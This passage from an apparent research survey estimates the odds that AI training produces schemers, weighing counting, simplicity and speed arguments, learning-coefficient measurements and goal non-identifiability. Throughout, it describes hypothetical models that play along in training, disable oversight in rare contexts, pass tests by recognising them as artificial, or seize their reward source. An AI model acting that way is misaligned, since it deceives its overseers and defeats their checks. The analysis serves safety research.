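The losses must be almost exactly equal for this comparison to hold. At a million data points, a difference in loss of only 0.000014 nats per data point cancels a difference of 1 in the coefficient. The formula also leaves out the constant c, which Scherlis and Belrose's method includes. If B has a coefficient higher by 1 but a constant 10¹² times as large, A becomes more probable only after about 10¹² data points. With enough data, the difference in coefficients always outweighs the difference in constants, but a real training run might never reach that point.

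The rule also assumes that training samples from the Bayesian posterior. Wang and Murfet call this correspondence "a hypothesis rather than a theorem". *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey of open problems for mathematicians, lists as a central unresolved question whether the theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

The coefficient can depend on more than description length. *Simple versus Short*, a note on an online forum, shows that in one setting the coefficient is also lower for computations that correct their own errors as they run. A goal with a short description could therefore have a higher coefficient than one with a longer description but a more robust implementation.

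### Coefficients of language models

Researchers estimate the coefficient by sampling parameters near their trained values. They add random noise and a pull back towards the starting point to ordinary gradient steps, and record how much the loss rises on average. The rise is larger when the loss is steep in more directions. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that without the pull, the samples could spread over many separate basins and would not describe the trained model.

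Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, applied this method to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. As a check, they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer possible values and recorded the fewest that kept each model's loss from rising by more than 0.5. Over long stretches of training, this number rose almost exactly in line with the estimated coefficient. However, both quantities rise as training proceeds, so the close fit is weaker evidence than it looks.

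The absolute values are much less trustworthy. For models with millions to billions of parameters, the estimates were only in the hundreds, which Urdshals and colleagues call unrealistic. The estimates also change with the noise strength, and the one setting the theory justifies is too unstable to use. The researchers therefore compare checkpoints of a single model under identical settings, hoping that the distortion is the same at each checkpoint.

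Scherlis and Belrose's results for Pythia 31M imply an exponent of about 15 million, half the number of parameters. They attribute such high values to using KL divergence or to the Gaussian initial distribution. Two ways of measuring how volume shrinks around similar models thus give results that differ by a factor of tens of thousands. With a million data points, an error of 10 in the difference between two coefficients changes the odds by 60 orders of magnitude.

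In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) identified a likely source of error. In Pythia-1B, the standard method moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer described the neighbourhood of the trained model. When the weights were pulled back toward their trained values strongly enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected almost nothing but that pull.

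Ji and colleagues instead kept their samples within a region where predictions stayed the same, and measured each of the model's 144 components at 154 checkpoints. They compared the results with a group of components they had separately shown to match brackets. As a component became more important to the task, the loss around its weights tended to become steeper, with a median correlation of 0.51, though much of this reflected a trend across all components. This supports using the geometry to follow how a skill develops, but it does not provide odds between two complete models.

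*Patterning in Practice* uses related techniques to reduce biases in reward models, the systems that score outputs during reinforcement learning. None of these studies estimates the coefficient for language models that have different goals but perform equally well in training.

### Two rules and two destinations

Wang and Murfet compared two solutions with equal loss in small transformers that classified strings of brackets. One rule checks that the brackets are properly nested, and the other checks only that there are as many opening as closing brackets. Both rules classify every training example correctly. Wang and Murfet calculated how each example affects the coefficient of each rule, then changed the mix of training data to raise the coefficient of the rule they did not want. When they trained new networks on the altered data, the proportion that learned each rule shifted as they predicted.

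So the coefficient can predict which way a change in data pushes gradient training. The experiment gives much weaker support to the n-to-1 rule. Under that rule, with a million examples, a coefficient difference of 0.5 implies odds of 1,000 to 1, so training runs should split between two learned rules only if their coefficients are almost equal.

The closest comparison of goals comes from reinforcement learning. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to agents that learn from reward and tested it on a simulated mouse looking for cheese in an 11 × 11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The 25 trained agents typically passed through three stages.

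| Behaviour | Mean coefficient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Moves up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| Heads for the corner, collecting the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Heads for the cheese wherever it is | 329 | 85 |

If training had stopped at the second stage, the agent would have had the wrong goal, which Elliott and colleagues connect to goal misgeneralisation. In their theory, a simple policy can be more probable than a better one until there is enough data. If going to the corner earned 0.05 less reward on average, a coefficient about 203 lower would keep that policy more probable for roughly the first 43,000 episodes.

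These coefficients do not give the odds between two goals that earn equal reward in training, because the cheese-seeking agents earned more reward. Always putting the cheese in the corner would make the rewards equal, but it would also change both coefficients, which depend on the training data. An agent would no longer lose reward for ignoring cheese outside the corner, so many of the weights that implement cheese-seeking could vary freely.

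The coefficient also varies among agents with the same behaviour. Over 10,000 episodes, a standard deviation of 85 corresponds to 340 orders of magnitude. Late in the third stage, the estimates gradually fell while the policy hardly changed, as training produced simpler implementations of it. The total probability of a goal would come mainly from its lowest-coefficient implementations, which a sample of 25 trained agents may not include.

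## Arguments that turn counts and complexity into odds on goals

Nobody has measured how much parameter space each class of goal fills, so people who want odds on scheming have argued from quantities they can estimate without a trained network, such as the number of goals that would produce a schemer, the length of each goal's description, or the computation needed to pursue it. None of these quantities is a probability, so each argument also needs a rule for converting its quantity into one.

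### Counting the goals that lead to scheming

Carlsmith illustrates the counting argument with a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins during an episode. An intended-goal system has to want gold coins in the episode. A misgeneralised system has to want something that almost always comes with them, and a reward-seeker has to want the reward. A schemer can want paperclips, staples or happiness, provided it wants them over the long term and expects good training performance to help it get them. Many more goals therefore lead to scheming than to the other classes, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

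The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2022) made a similar count in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. He argued that a system can share the developers' values exactly in essentially one way, and can defer to whatever the developers want in several ways. But a system that behaves well only to serve some further goal could, on his account, have almost any goal.

To get from these counts to odds, write N for the number of goals in a class and p for the average probability that training produces any one of them. With S for schemers and O for everything else,

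log₂ (odds of a schemer) = log₂ (N_S / N_O) + log₂ (p_S / p_O)

Carlsmith's "strict counting argument" sets the last term to zero. This assumes that training is equally likely to produce each individual model that scores well, whichever class it belongs to. Carlsmith doesn't accept this assumption, because the classes differ in ways that might affect training. He compares the problem to guessing where a man went for dinner. Even if there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, a man who prefers Mexican food will go to a Mexican restaurant.

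Training might easily overcome even a huge advantage in count. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every other goal. Carlsmith points out that if each gradient step can halve the space of goals, 100 steps' worth of selection would cancel this ratio, and a very large training run may have more than a million steps. But a step that improves schemers and the rest equally doesn't change the ratio, so the result depends on whether schemers perform worse, and by how much. If training weighted networks by e^(−nL), as a Bayesian learner does, schemers would lose their whole 100-bit advantage over a million data points if their loss were 0.00007 nats per point higher.

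The hazy counting argument is the version that persuades Carlsmith. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still score well, so without a strong reason to think training avoids them, scheming deserves substantial weight. Having many ways to arise makes scheming a robust possibility. Carlsmith would give less weight to the possibility of a model that plays along in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises. He calls the argument unprincipled and suspects it may appeal to him partly because the people around him take scheming seriously.

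One way to make the argument more precise is to assign probabilities to two possibilities about training. Suppose there is a 10% chance that training picks among high-scoring goals roughly evenly, in which case it almost certainly produces a schemer, and that otherwise the chance of a schemer is 5%. The total is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14.5%, whether schemer goals outnumber the others by 2¹⁰⁰ or by 2¹⁰⁰⁰. About two-thirds of that total comes from the 10% and the rest from the 5%, and both figures are judgements about training.

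### The same reasoning applied to memorising

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) argues that experience with neural networks has already shown this kind of reasoning to be wrong. It gives a parallel argument about memorising. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while a network that only memorises its training data can give any answers on other inputs. There are therefore more ways to memorise than to generalise. By the same reasoning, training should produce networks that memorise, but in practice trained networks usually generalise.

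Belrose and Pope's example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training examples. Only about 1 in 2^614,000,000 of these functions gets more than half of all sums right, a share Belrose and Pope found too small for standard software to calculate. If training were equally likely to pick any of the fitting functions, no network would learn to add, but networks do generalise on this problem.

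The parallel argument also conflicts with the finding that wider networks usually generalise better. It predicts that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can compute more bad functions. An inability to compute the bad functions doesn't explain the finding, because researchers have deliberately trained "poisoned" networks that classify nearly all their training examples correctly but score below 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. An ordinary network in the same experiment scored 98.5%, and the poisoned ones were close to it in parameter space.

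Belrose and Pope trace both arguments to the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no known reason to favour one. But the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. Dividing systems into schemers and non-schemers gives a 50% chance of scheming, Carlsmith's four classes give 25%, and a list of individual goals gives close to 100%. Belrose and Pope reject the principle altogether and apply the same criticism to the hazy argument. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, which is about ten bits against.

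The addition example is strong evidence against the strict argument, because a network's bias overcame a count of hundreds of millions of bits, far more than a 100-bit majority of schemer goals. But the example doesn't show which goals the bias favors. It also doesn't show that counts never matter. In the tanh networks with large initial weights, the number of complex functions outweighed a strong bias towards each simple one.

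### What the replies leave standing

Hubinger replied that the parody counts functions when it should count programs or parameter settings. Suppose a learner picks at random among 1,000-bit programs that fit some points on a straight line. A program that describes the line might need 100 bits, leaving 900 free for comments or unused code. A program that stores every point in a table might need 600 bits, leaving only 400 free, including any that set its answers elsewhere. There are then 2⁵⁰⁰ times as many programs for the line as for the table, so far more programs generalise than memorise, even though the reverse is true of functions. Hubinger says that his own argument about scheming was always about programs or parameter settings, and that a count of those correctly predicts generalisation.

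Carlsmith replied that success in one domain doesn't automatically transfer to another. Suppose Bob's town has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and we learn that Bob went golfing last week. We can infer that he prefers golf to films, but we learn little about whether he will choose one of the town's thousand Chinese restaurants or one of its hundred Mexican ones. Similarly, the fact that training doesn't produce memorisers counts against scheming only if generalising networks and non-schemers share some property that training favours and that memorisers and schemers lack. A schemer pursues the same goal on training data and new data, so it isn't obviously like a memoriser. The most natural candidate for the shared property is simplicity, but some people argue that schemers have the simpler goals.

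Belrose and Pope give some direct reasons to think the bias disfavours schemers. One is that networks tend toward functions whose output changes little when the input changes, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could get away with misbehaving. Experiments on random networks support the general tendency. But a model that follows instructions must also respond very differently to two requests that differ only in the word "not", and training routinely produces such models. The tendency would count specifically against schemers only if their switch in behaviour were harder to learn than the many sharp distinctions every useful model makes.

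Although Hubinger and Belrose disagree, their views imply that both would accept a measured prior in place of a bare count. Hubinger is willing to count over the actual parameter space but thinks researchers don't yet understand it well enough. Belrose thinks the correct calculation would weight parameter settings by the distribution that initialises the network, and wouldn't call that a counting argument because it doesn't appeal to indifference. Belrose later helped develop the local-volume method, but its estimates were too inconsistent to distinguish aligned from misaligned language models.

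### Complexity as world model, optimiser and goal

Instead of counting goals, someone can compare how much information each class of system has to store. Hubinger splits a system into three parts:

K(system) ≈ K(world model) + K(optimiser) + K(goal)

The world model is the system's knowledge of how things work, and the optimiser is the part that finds ways to reach a goal. Hubinger assumes that training is so varied and demanding that any successful system must understand the world and know exactly what the developers want. Every class then needs much the same world model and optimiser, so the comparison between classes depends only on the goal.

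| Hubinger's class | What its simplest goal must contain | If the training objective becomes more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned: has the developers' objective as its own | The whole objective | The goal becomes more complex |
| Corrigibly aligned: finds out what the developers want and does that | A reliable way to identify what they want | The goal becomes more complex, but less so |
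| Deceptively aligned: a schemer | Any long-term aim | The goal stays the same |

If the developers' objective is complex enough, the schemer has the simplest goal. A schemer also has to work out what the training rewards, but Hubinger argues that it does this afresh each time it runs, using knowledge every class of model already has. This takes computation but does not lengthen the description. Carlsmith is less sure, because reasoning about when to play along and when to defect might need its own parameters. Those would add complexity, which could outweigh any reduction from having a simpler goal.

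The argument is also weaker when the objective is simple. Hubinger thinks pretraining is less likely to produce schemers because predicting text is an easy objective to specify, and Carlsmith notes that developers might reward something as simple as collecting gold coins. A system with the intended goal needs a full account of human values only if training rewards one.

Belrose and Pope also parody this argument by reasoning that a preference for simplicity should favour memorising, because a memorising network could have a very simple rule, such as "always output 0", for everything outside its training set. This parody is less convincing because, as Carlsmith replied, fitting the training data and then switching to a different function isn't obviously simple. The network also has to store which inputs were in the training set.

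Hubinger concludes that gradient training will produce schemers by default, but he doesn't estimate how strongly it favours them. He describes developers as some number of "bits underwater". If the number is ten, a modest technique such as combining several models might be enough. If it is 10,000, developers might have to change training fundamentally. He says it is unclear which number is closer.

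### A goal can point at a concept

Carlsmith tries to limit how many fewer parameters a schemer's goal could need. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to store at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most a million parameters. A schemer with a one-parameter goal would then free up at most about a millionth of the model's capacity by leaving honesty out of its goal.

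But a schemer also needs the concept. It has to understand honesty to imitate an honest system, and reward to earn it. A goal therefore adds only the information needed to connect a concept the model already has to the part that chooses actions. The goal could be an instruction such as "pursue that", with a pointer to the concept. It isn't clear why pointing to a complicated concept should take more information than pointing to a simple one. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* may take longer to learn, but once someone has both concepts, the goal of pursuing it may be no harder to specify.

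Some concepts might still be easier to point at than others. Carlsmith imagines a database in which the specified goal is at location 12,634 and reward is at location 35,364. If any goals that lead to scheming are in the first hundred locations, a schemer can have a shorter pointer than a model with either of those goals. He thinks this is probably the best form of the simplicity argument, though he doubts that real models work much like a database.

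Carlsmith then puts an upper bound on how many parameters a simpler goal could save. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts that could serve as goals, about 10¹⁵, an efficient code needs no more than 50 bits per concept on average. At one parameter per bit, an average pointer uses at most 50 more parameters than the shortest one, which is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. He concludes that the simplicity advantage is plausibly very small.

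### What fifty bits are worth

Whether 50 parameters is a small advantage depends on how training converts parameters into probability. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways simplicity could matter. It could matter only through reward, because a simpler goal leaves more parameters free for improving performance, or training could favour simpler solutions even when they perform no better. His comparison with total capacity is relevant to the first case, but the function prior is an example of the second, where a few bits can matter a great deal.

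| How training treats a saving of 50 bits | Resulting odds for the simpler goal |
|---|---|
| Probability halves with each bit (slope 1) | About 10¹⁵ to 1 |
| Probability halves every ten bits (slope 0.1) | 32 to 1 |
| Only the share of capacity matters | Almost exactly even |
| The local learning coefficient decides, with a million data points | Up to 10¹⁵⁰ to 1 |

For the third row, suppose freeing one twenty-billionth of the parameters raises average reward by the same proportion. Even after 100 million episodes, a Bayesian learner's odds would change by only about half a percent.

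The last row applies the formula from singular learning theory, in which each parameter that the data fully determine adds ½ to the coefficient. An intended-goal system might need 50 such parameters to keep its pointer in place. In a schemer, they could vary freely, because any long-term goal would produce the same behaviour in training. The coefficients would then differ by 25, and the odds in favour of the schemer would be a million to the power of 25. This is a limiting case, and any parameters the schemer needs for its extra reasoning would reduce its advantage. Depending on which account of training is correct, the same 50 parameters could contribute nothing or about 500 bits.

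The counts have to enter the calculation as well. Suppose 2⁵⁰ goals lead to scheming and each takes 50 bits to specify, while a single rival goal takes almost none. Relative to the rival, the schemer goals together have a probability of

2⁵⁰ × 2^(−50a) = 2^(50(1 − a))

At a slope of 1, the number of goals and the penalty for complexity cancel, as they do for functions, and the odds are even. The odds are 32 to 1 in favour of the many complex goals at a slope of 0.9, and 32 to 1 against them at 1.1. So the counting argument favours the complex goals only if the slope is below 1, while an argument from the simplest goal is strongest when the slope is well above 1.

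A comment on Belrose and Pope's essay explains intuitively why the two arguments merge at a slope of 1. The phrase "the goal is" is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness". If a program stops after the shorter phrase, whatever random bits come next become its goal. The shorter specification is simple because it leaves the goal open, and it allows as many goals as there are ways to fill in those bits. This also means that Hubinger's shortcut of judging each class by its simplest member can badly underestimate the probability of a class. In the calculation above, the class is 2⁵⁰ times as probable as any one of its members.

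Carlsmith's imaginary database illustrates how the effect of the slope depends on the specified goal's location. Suppose there are 2⁵⁰ locations, and a concept at location r takes about log₂ r bits to look up, so its probability is proportional to r^(−a). Suppose also that every goal except the specified one leads to scheming.

| Slope | Odds of a schemer, specified goal at location 12,634 | Odds of a schemer, specified goal at location 1 |
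|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 billion to 1 | 67 million to 1 |
| 1 | 445,000 to 1 | 34 to 1 |
| 1.5 | 3.7 million to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 2 | 260 million to 1 | 1 to 1.6 |

With the specified goal at location 12,634, schemers are collectively more probable than the specified goal at every slope. At low slopes this is because there are so many of them, and at high slopes it is because a few of them have the very first locations. If training makes the specified goal the easiest concept to point at, the schemers' lead shrinks quickly as the slope rises and disappears at a slope of about 1.7. An argument for or against scheming therefore needs to establish how steeply probability falls with complexity and which concepts are easiest to turn into goals.

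No one has measured either slope for goals. The slopes of about 1 and 0.65 came from untrained networks computing functions of seven binary inputs, where the bits described lists of 128 answers. The bits in a pointer instead specify one concept inside a model that has already learned many. The same slope may not apply there, and a single slope may not describe all goals. To measure the slope for goals, someone would have to run training many times with goals of known complexity that all fit the training data equally well, and count how often each one appeared.

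Carlsmith notes that if training selects very strongly for simple goals and the route it takes doesn't matter, schemers should end up with the simplest long-term goal available, even one unrelated to training. For example, a model trained on gold coins might develop the goal of maximising hydrogen. He doubts this, and most accounts of scheming describe goals with some connection to training, such as a long-term goal involving gold things. The connection might arise because concepts prominent in training are easier to turn into goals. But the specified goal and reward are about as prominent as any concept could be, so this would make non-schemers more likely too.

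### Speed as a rival bias

A schemer has to do more reasoning than a system with the intended goal, and description length does not capture this. Hubinger notes that an intended-goal system can pursue its objective directly, while a schemer must first work out that pursuing the training objective now will serve its own goal later. This extra reasoning counts against schemers if training favours fast computations as well as short descriptions.

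The size of the effect again depends on how extra computation is converted into bits, and it can be much larger if that computation reduces reward. One rule, also due to Levin, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so doubling the time adds one bit. Under this rule, a schemer that needed 1% more computation would be penalised by only about 0.014 bits. But if developers penalised long reasoning and the extra steps reduced the schemer's reward by 0.1%, its disadvantage under a learner that weighted agents by total reward would exceed 1,400 bits after a million episodes.

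Hubinger doubts that a preference for speed will prevent scheming, because he thinks a strong one makes models perform worse. He cites language models of different sizes trained on a translation task. The smallest models that could fit the training data perfectly did worst on new data, and larger ones did better. He treats the smallest model that fits as the one that uses the least computation, and infers that a preference for simplicity works better on real-world data than a preference for speed.

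This evidence is hard to interpret because a smaller model has fewer parameters and also does less computation. Carlsmith measures an algorithm's simplicity by the number of parameters it needs, so by that measure the same result could seem to count against a preference for simplicity. The experiment does show that picking the smallest network that fits is a bad way to get good generalisation, but it doesn't separate a bias towards simplicity from a bias towards less computation.

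Belrose and Pope make the related argument that scheming is doubtful because deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones and so have difficulty with long chains of if-then reasoning. This limits what a model can work out in a single pass from input to output, but a model that writes out its reasoning can take many passes, each building on the text so far. Hubinger suggests that written reasoning might create pressure towards the shortest reasoning on each input. A model would then have no reason to scheme on easy inputs, but might still do so on inputs that require long reasoning anyway.

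### If the route matters

The arguments from counting, simplicity and speed compare finished systems, so they depend on training producing much the same system whatever course it takes. Hubinger leans slightly towards thinking it does, partly because of experiments in which gradient training and random sampling produced similar functions. But he also cites evidence against this, such as copies of one language model that generalised very differently after fine-tuning on the same data. He therefore makes a separate argument for the case where the course of training affects the result.

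Early in training, a model learns rough stand-ins for what the developers want. In a video game where the coin is always at the right-hand edge, it might learn to go right. Later it learns enough about the world to understand what the training rewards, but its goals are still the rough stand-ins. Gradient training could fix this by perfecting the stand-ins, or by replacing them with a pointer to what the developers want, and Hubinger expects both to take many small corrections. Gradient training could also turn the stand-ins into long-term goals. The model can already plan, so it would then play along with training, and its performance would improve at once. After that, changing the goals would no longer improve performance, so gradient training would mostly leave them alone.

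This argument depends on how much each small change to the network would improve performance and on the order in which the model learns things, not on a slope or a count. Hubinger compares only one plausible route to each class and says that a proper analysis would add up the probabilities of all the routes. The argument also assumes that the step from a short-term stand-in to a long-term goal is small, but the talk includes no measurement of that step.

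### Separating fitness from the implicit prior

Most of these considerations fit into the behavioral selection model, which appeared in December 2025. The model treats an AI system as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are internal computations that influence the system's behaviour. Training gives a pattern more influence if the behaviour it causes earns reward. A pattern's fitness is how much its own behaviour leads to it having influence in deployment. The implicit prior covers everything else that affects which patterns survive.

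The model estimates a pattern's fitness by tracing cause and effect. Suppose a coding agent's reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model. A pattern that aims for reward does well because reward leads directly to more influence. A pattern that aims for paperclips in the distant future also does well, because influence in deployment is a step towards making them. A pattern that aims for a high reward number in the log files does well if it can raise that number only by passing tests, but gains nothing if it can edit the log without affecting the real reward.

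Reward-seekers, schemers and well-tuned patchworks can all be maximally fit, so the odds between them depend on the implicit prior, which the counting and simplicity arguments try to estimate. Speed can affect either fitness or the prior. A penalty for long answers changes fitness through reward, while a transformer's limited number of layers restricts what it can compute regardless of reward. Sorting the arguments this way makes it easier to avoid counting the same effect twice, but it doesn't tell us how quickly a goal's probability falls as its complexity rises.

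Developers can also change fitness by testing models before they deploy them. Suppose they credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept and might then fail the test, while a schemer that wants to be deployed has a reason to refuse. Suppose also that the prior favors reward-seekers over schemers by six bits, or 64 to 1, and that the test removes 99% of reward-seekers but only 20% of schemers. The test then shifts the odds toward schemers by a factor of 80, or about 6.3 bits, so the two end up about equally likely. A prior measured only over the results of training would not include this shift.

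The paper describing the model recommends treating fitness as one factor in a system's likely motivations, rather than predicting whichever motivation scores highest. Real training doesn't optimise behaviour indefinitely, so the implicit prior still matters when it ends.

In a later clarification, the author said the original essay should have put more emphasis on what the model leaves out. The most important omission is a system's own reflection and deliberation, which might be the main influence on its motivations. The author also expects something like cultural evolution once systems can stay coherent for long periods, share memories and communicate effectively with other copies of themselves. Motivations could then keep changing during deployment. In that case, even exact odds on a system's goals at the end of training would not be enough to predict which goals it pursues months later.

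## Why a prior over functions is not yet a prior over goals

Suppose researchers knew P(f) for every function a network can compute, and had shown that gradient training picks among the fitting functions in the same proportions. They would know how probable each pattern of behaviour is, but they would still have to convert those probabilities into odds on goals. For a class of goals G, such as those of schemers, the conversion is a weighted sum over all functions:

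P(G | S) = Σ P(G | f) × P(f | S)

Here S is the training data, P(f | S) is the probability that training produces the function f, and P(G | f) is the probability that a system computing f has a goal in G. The experiments on inductive bias give evidence about P(f | S) but not about P(G | f). For realistic tasks, they also do not specify the outputs of f in situations where different goals would lead to different behavior.

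### Situations missing from the list

Mingard and colleagues define a function by the labels a network gives to a fixed list of inputs, which can't include every possible photograph. Two networks that label every listed photograph alike count as the same function, even if they would treat other photographs differently. P(f) is therefore the total probability of the many complete functions that give those labels, and these can include both an honest model and a schemer if the two agree on the list.

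Local volume has a similar problem, because Scherlis and Belrose apply their tolerance, usually 0.01 nats, to an average over a dataset. Take an honest language model and a second model that behaves identically except in one context in a million, where it has a real chance to disable its oversight. Suppose the two differ by 5 nats in that context. This is a large difference: if the honest model is almost certain to report the chance, the other reports it less than 1% of the time. But the average divergence is only

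5 × 0.000001 = 0.000005 nats

which is 2,000 times smaller than the tolerance. If the second model is close enough to the first in parameter space, one measured volume contains both. The dangerous context could come up as often as once in 500 before the average reached the tolerance.

A real measurement would probably miss the context. Scherlis and Belrose tested Pythia 31M on 20 pieces of text containing a total of 10,926 tokens. A one-in-a-million context has about a 1% chance of appearing in a sample of that size. If it appeared once, it would add less than 0.0005 nats to the average.

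Lowering the tolerance would not help much. The tolerance would have to fall below 0.000005 nats to exclude the second model. If the volume shrank with the tolerance at the rate Pythia's did, this would reduce it by about 50 million orders of magnitude. The stricter limit would also exclude networks that differ harmlessly in how they handle ordinary text.

Changing the inputs is more promising. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring divergence on a narrow set of inputs, and they hope such estimates will eventually help detect scheming and other hidden behaviour. If half the test contexts offered a chance to disable oversight, the two models would differ by 2.5 nats on average, far more than the tolerance. Researchers could then take the networks that handle ordinary text the same way and compare the volume of those that report the chance with the volume of those that take it. That ratio is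 close to what a prior over goals requires. However, someone has to write the test contexts, and a schemer that recognises them as artificial would behave honestly in them, so the two models would agree on the narrow set as well.

### One behaviour, many goals

Knowing everything an agent would do does not determine its goal, because behaviour depends on both the goal and how the agent pursues it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) represent a person by a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes any biases. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R), the rule for what the person does in every situation. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, since the planner might ignore the reward and produce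 that policy anyway.

The natural response is to prefer simple pairs of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some absurd pairs are among the simplest. For a robot arm that crates soft tomatoes, the candidates include these:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Competent: chooses the actions that earn the most | Points for soft tomatoes in the crate |
| Perverse: chooses the actions that earn the least | Points lost for soft tomatoes in the crate |
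| Indifferent: follows the arm's policy whatever the reward | Zero for everything |
| Greedy: takes whichever action pays most immediately | One point for doing what the policy does, zero for anything else |

All four pairs produce the same behaviour. The argument that the absurd ones are simple takes four steps.

1. A program that describes any compatible pair needs only a few more instructions to produce the policy, because it can apply the planner to the reward function.
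2. With the policy in hand, a few more instructions produce the indifferent pair or the greedy pair.
3. The indifferent and greedy pairs are therefore at most c bits longer than the shortest compatible pair, where c is the length of the added instructions.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes few instructions, so every pair has an opposite of about the same complexity.

The argument requires a programming language in which these instructions are short. Someone could invent a language that gives the correct pair a one-character name, but they would already have to know which pair is correct. Penalizing computing time as well as length doesn't remove the problem, because the indifferent planner takes no longer to run than the policy itself. This matters in practice because, whatever a machine does on the person's behalf, some compatible reward function makes the machine's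 loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

"About the same complexity" still allows a difference of c bits. If c is 10 and the slope is 1, the sensible pair could be about 1,000 times as probable as the absurd ones without contradicting the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is well above the minimum complexity, because it would have to specify exactly how strong each human bias is, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for chocolate or for wine. Their support for this is mostly qualitative, and it is weaker for an AI system whose behaviour really does come from a compact goal and a general planner. In that case the true pair might be the shortest one that produces the policy, and the absurd pairs would be longer because they add instructions to it.

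The same construction causes trouble in physics too. A single law could prescribe every event in the history of the universe regardless of the initial conditions, and it would be only slightly longer than the usual laws and initial conditions combined. So the difficulty may arise whenever we split something into two unobserved parts, such as a goal and a planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding assumptions about what counts as roughly rational and which rewards are likely. Observation alone can't supply these normative assumptions. A common one is noisy rationality, under which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. They consider this too strong for humans, whose errors are often systematic, but point to a method that starts from noisy rationality and then adjusts the planner to fit the observed behaviour.

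Looking inside the algorithm can also help identify the goal. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and expect to win, or want to flatter Bob and expect to lose. One algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. Another estimates it from Bob's confident play and calls if it is below half. The call is the same, but we can infer a different goal from each algorithm. This works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning.

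Assuming competence would rule out the perverse arm, which would have to be an expert planner that always fails. It would not separate a system with the intended goal from a schemer, because both are competent and do well in training. Telling them apart requires either situations in which their goals lead to different actions or evidence from inside the network.

If developers knew a system's complete function, meaning what it would do in every possible situation, they would not need to know its goal. They could treat systems with the same function alike and classify functions by conduct, for example by whether the system ever disables oversight. But no one has the complete function. People usually appeal to goals to predict behaviour in situations no one has tested, and the ambiguity about goals returns in those situations.

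### Where the boundaries fall

The prior probability of a class of functions depends on which functions it contains. For example, a prior that is nearly flat across levels of complexity makes each simple function much more probable than each complex one, but makes the simple levels hardly more probable in total than the complex levels. Complexity at least provides a natural scale for grouping functions, but there is no such scale for grouping them by goal.

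Suppose a measured prior gives a 20% chance that the arm crates ripe tomatoes everywhere, a 25% chance that it openly pursues red things, and a 30% chance that it earns points from the scoring camera and idles when the camera is off. The prior also gives a 15% chance that the arm earns points until it can seize the camera and award itself more, and a 10% chance that it earns points until it can seize the whole farm for an unrelated goal.

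| Class of concern | What it includes | Probability | Odds against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemers in Carlsmith's sense | Seizing the farm | 10% | 1 to 9 |
| Systems that seize control when they can | Seizing the camera or the farm | 25% | 1 to 3 |
| Systems that behave well for the sake of the score | The above, and idling when the camera is off | 55% | 11 to 9 |

This problem is milder than the one Belrose and Pope raised about the principle of indifference, where dividing the possibilities differently changes the probability of a single outcome. Here, regrouping the behaviours changes only which class's probability we are asking about, and each behaviour keeps its own probability. The best reply is to choose the class in advance, based on the decision at hand. Someone deciding whether to let the arm run unsupervised should probably use the 25%.

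A class defined by conduct still needs a threshold for how many situations the arm must misbehave in, and the odds can be very sensitive to that threshold. Suppose the arm could misbehave in any of 1,000 situations. Each exception adds ten bits to the function's description, roughly enough to name one situation. At slope 1, a function with one exception is about a thousandth as probable as perfect behaviour, but there are 1,000 such functions. Adding up all the combinations gives odds of about 5 to 3 that the arm misbehaves in at least one situation. The odds are about 1 to 3 for at least two situations and 1 to 12 for at least three. Moving the threshold from one situation to three therefore changes the odds by a factor of 20.

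Grouping also makes it easy to confuse a simple hypothesis with a simple algorithm. In the *Simplicity arguments* section of his report, Carlsmith compares the hypothesis that a murderer is a man with the hypothesis that he is a man with brown hair and a dog. The first needs less evidence because it covers more suspects. Similarly, "training produces a schemer" may need little evidence because so many systems would satisfy it, even if each schemer's algorithm is complicated.

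### Patchworks of drives

Hubinger divides a system into a world model, an optimiser and a goal, which assumes that the goal is a separate part with its own description length. Carlsmith allows that goal-directedness may be "messy", with no such clean division. A trained system could also have many drives that operate in different contexts. The arm might reach for red things under the camera, loosen its grip near people, and repeat its previous movement when the conveyor belt is crowded. Each drive needs to have earned reward only in its own contexts, and together the drives could score as well as a single goal.

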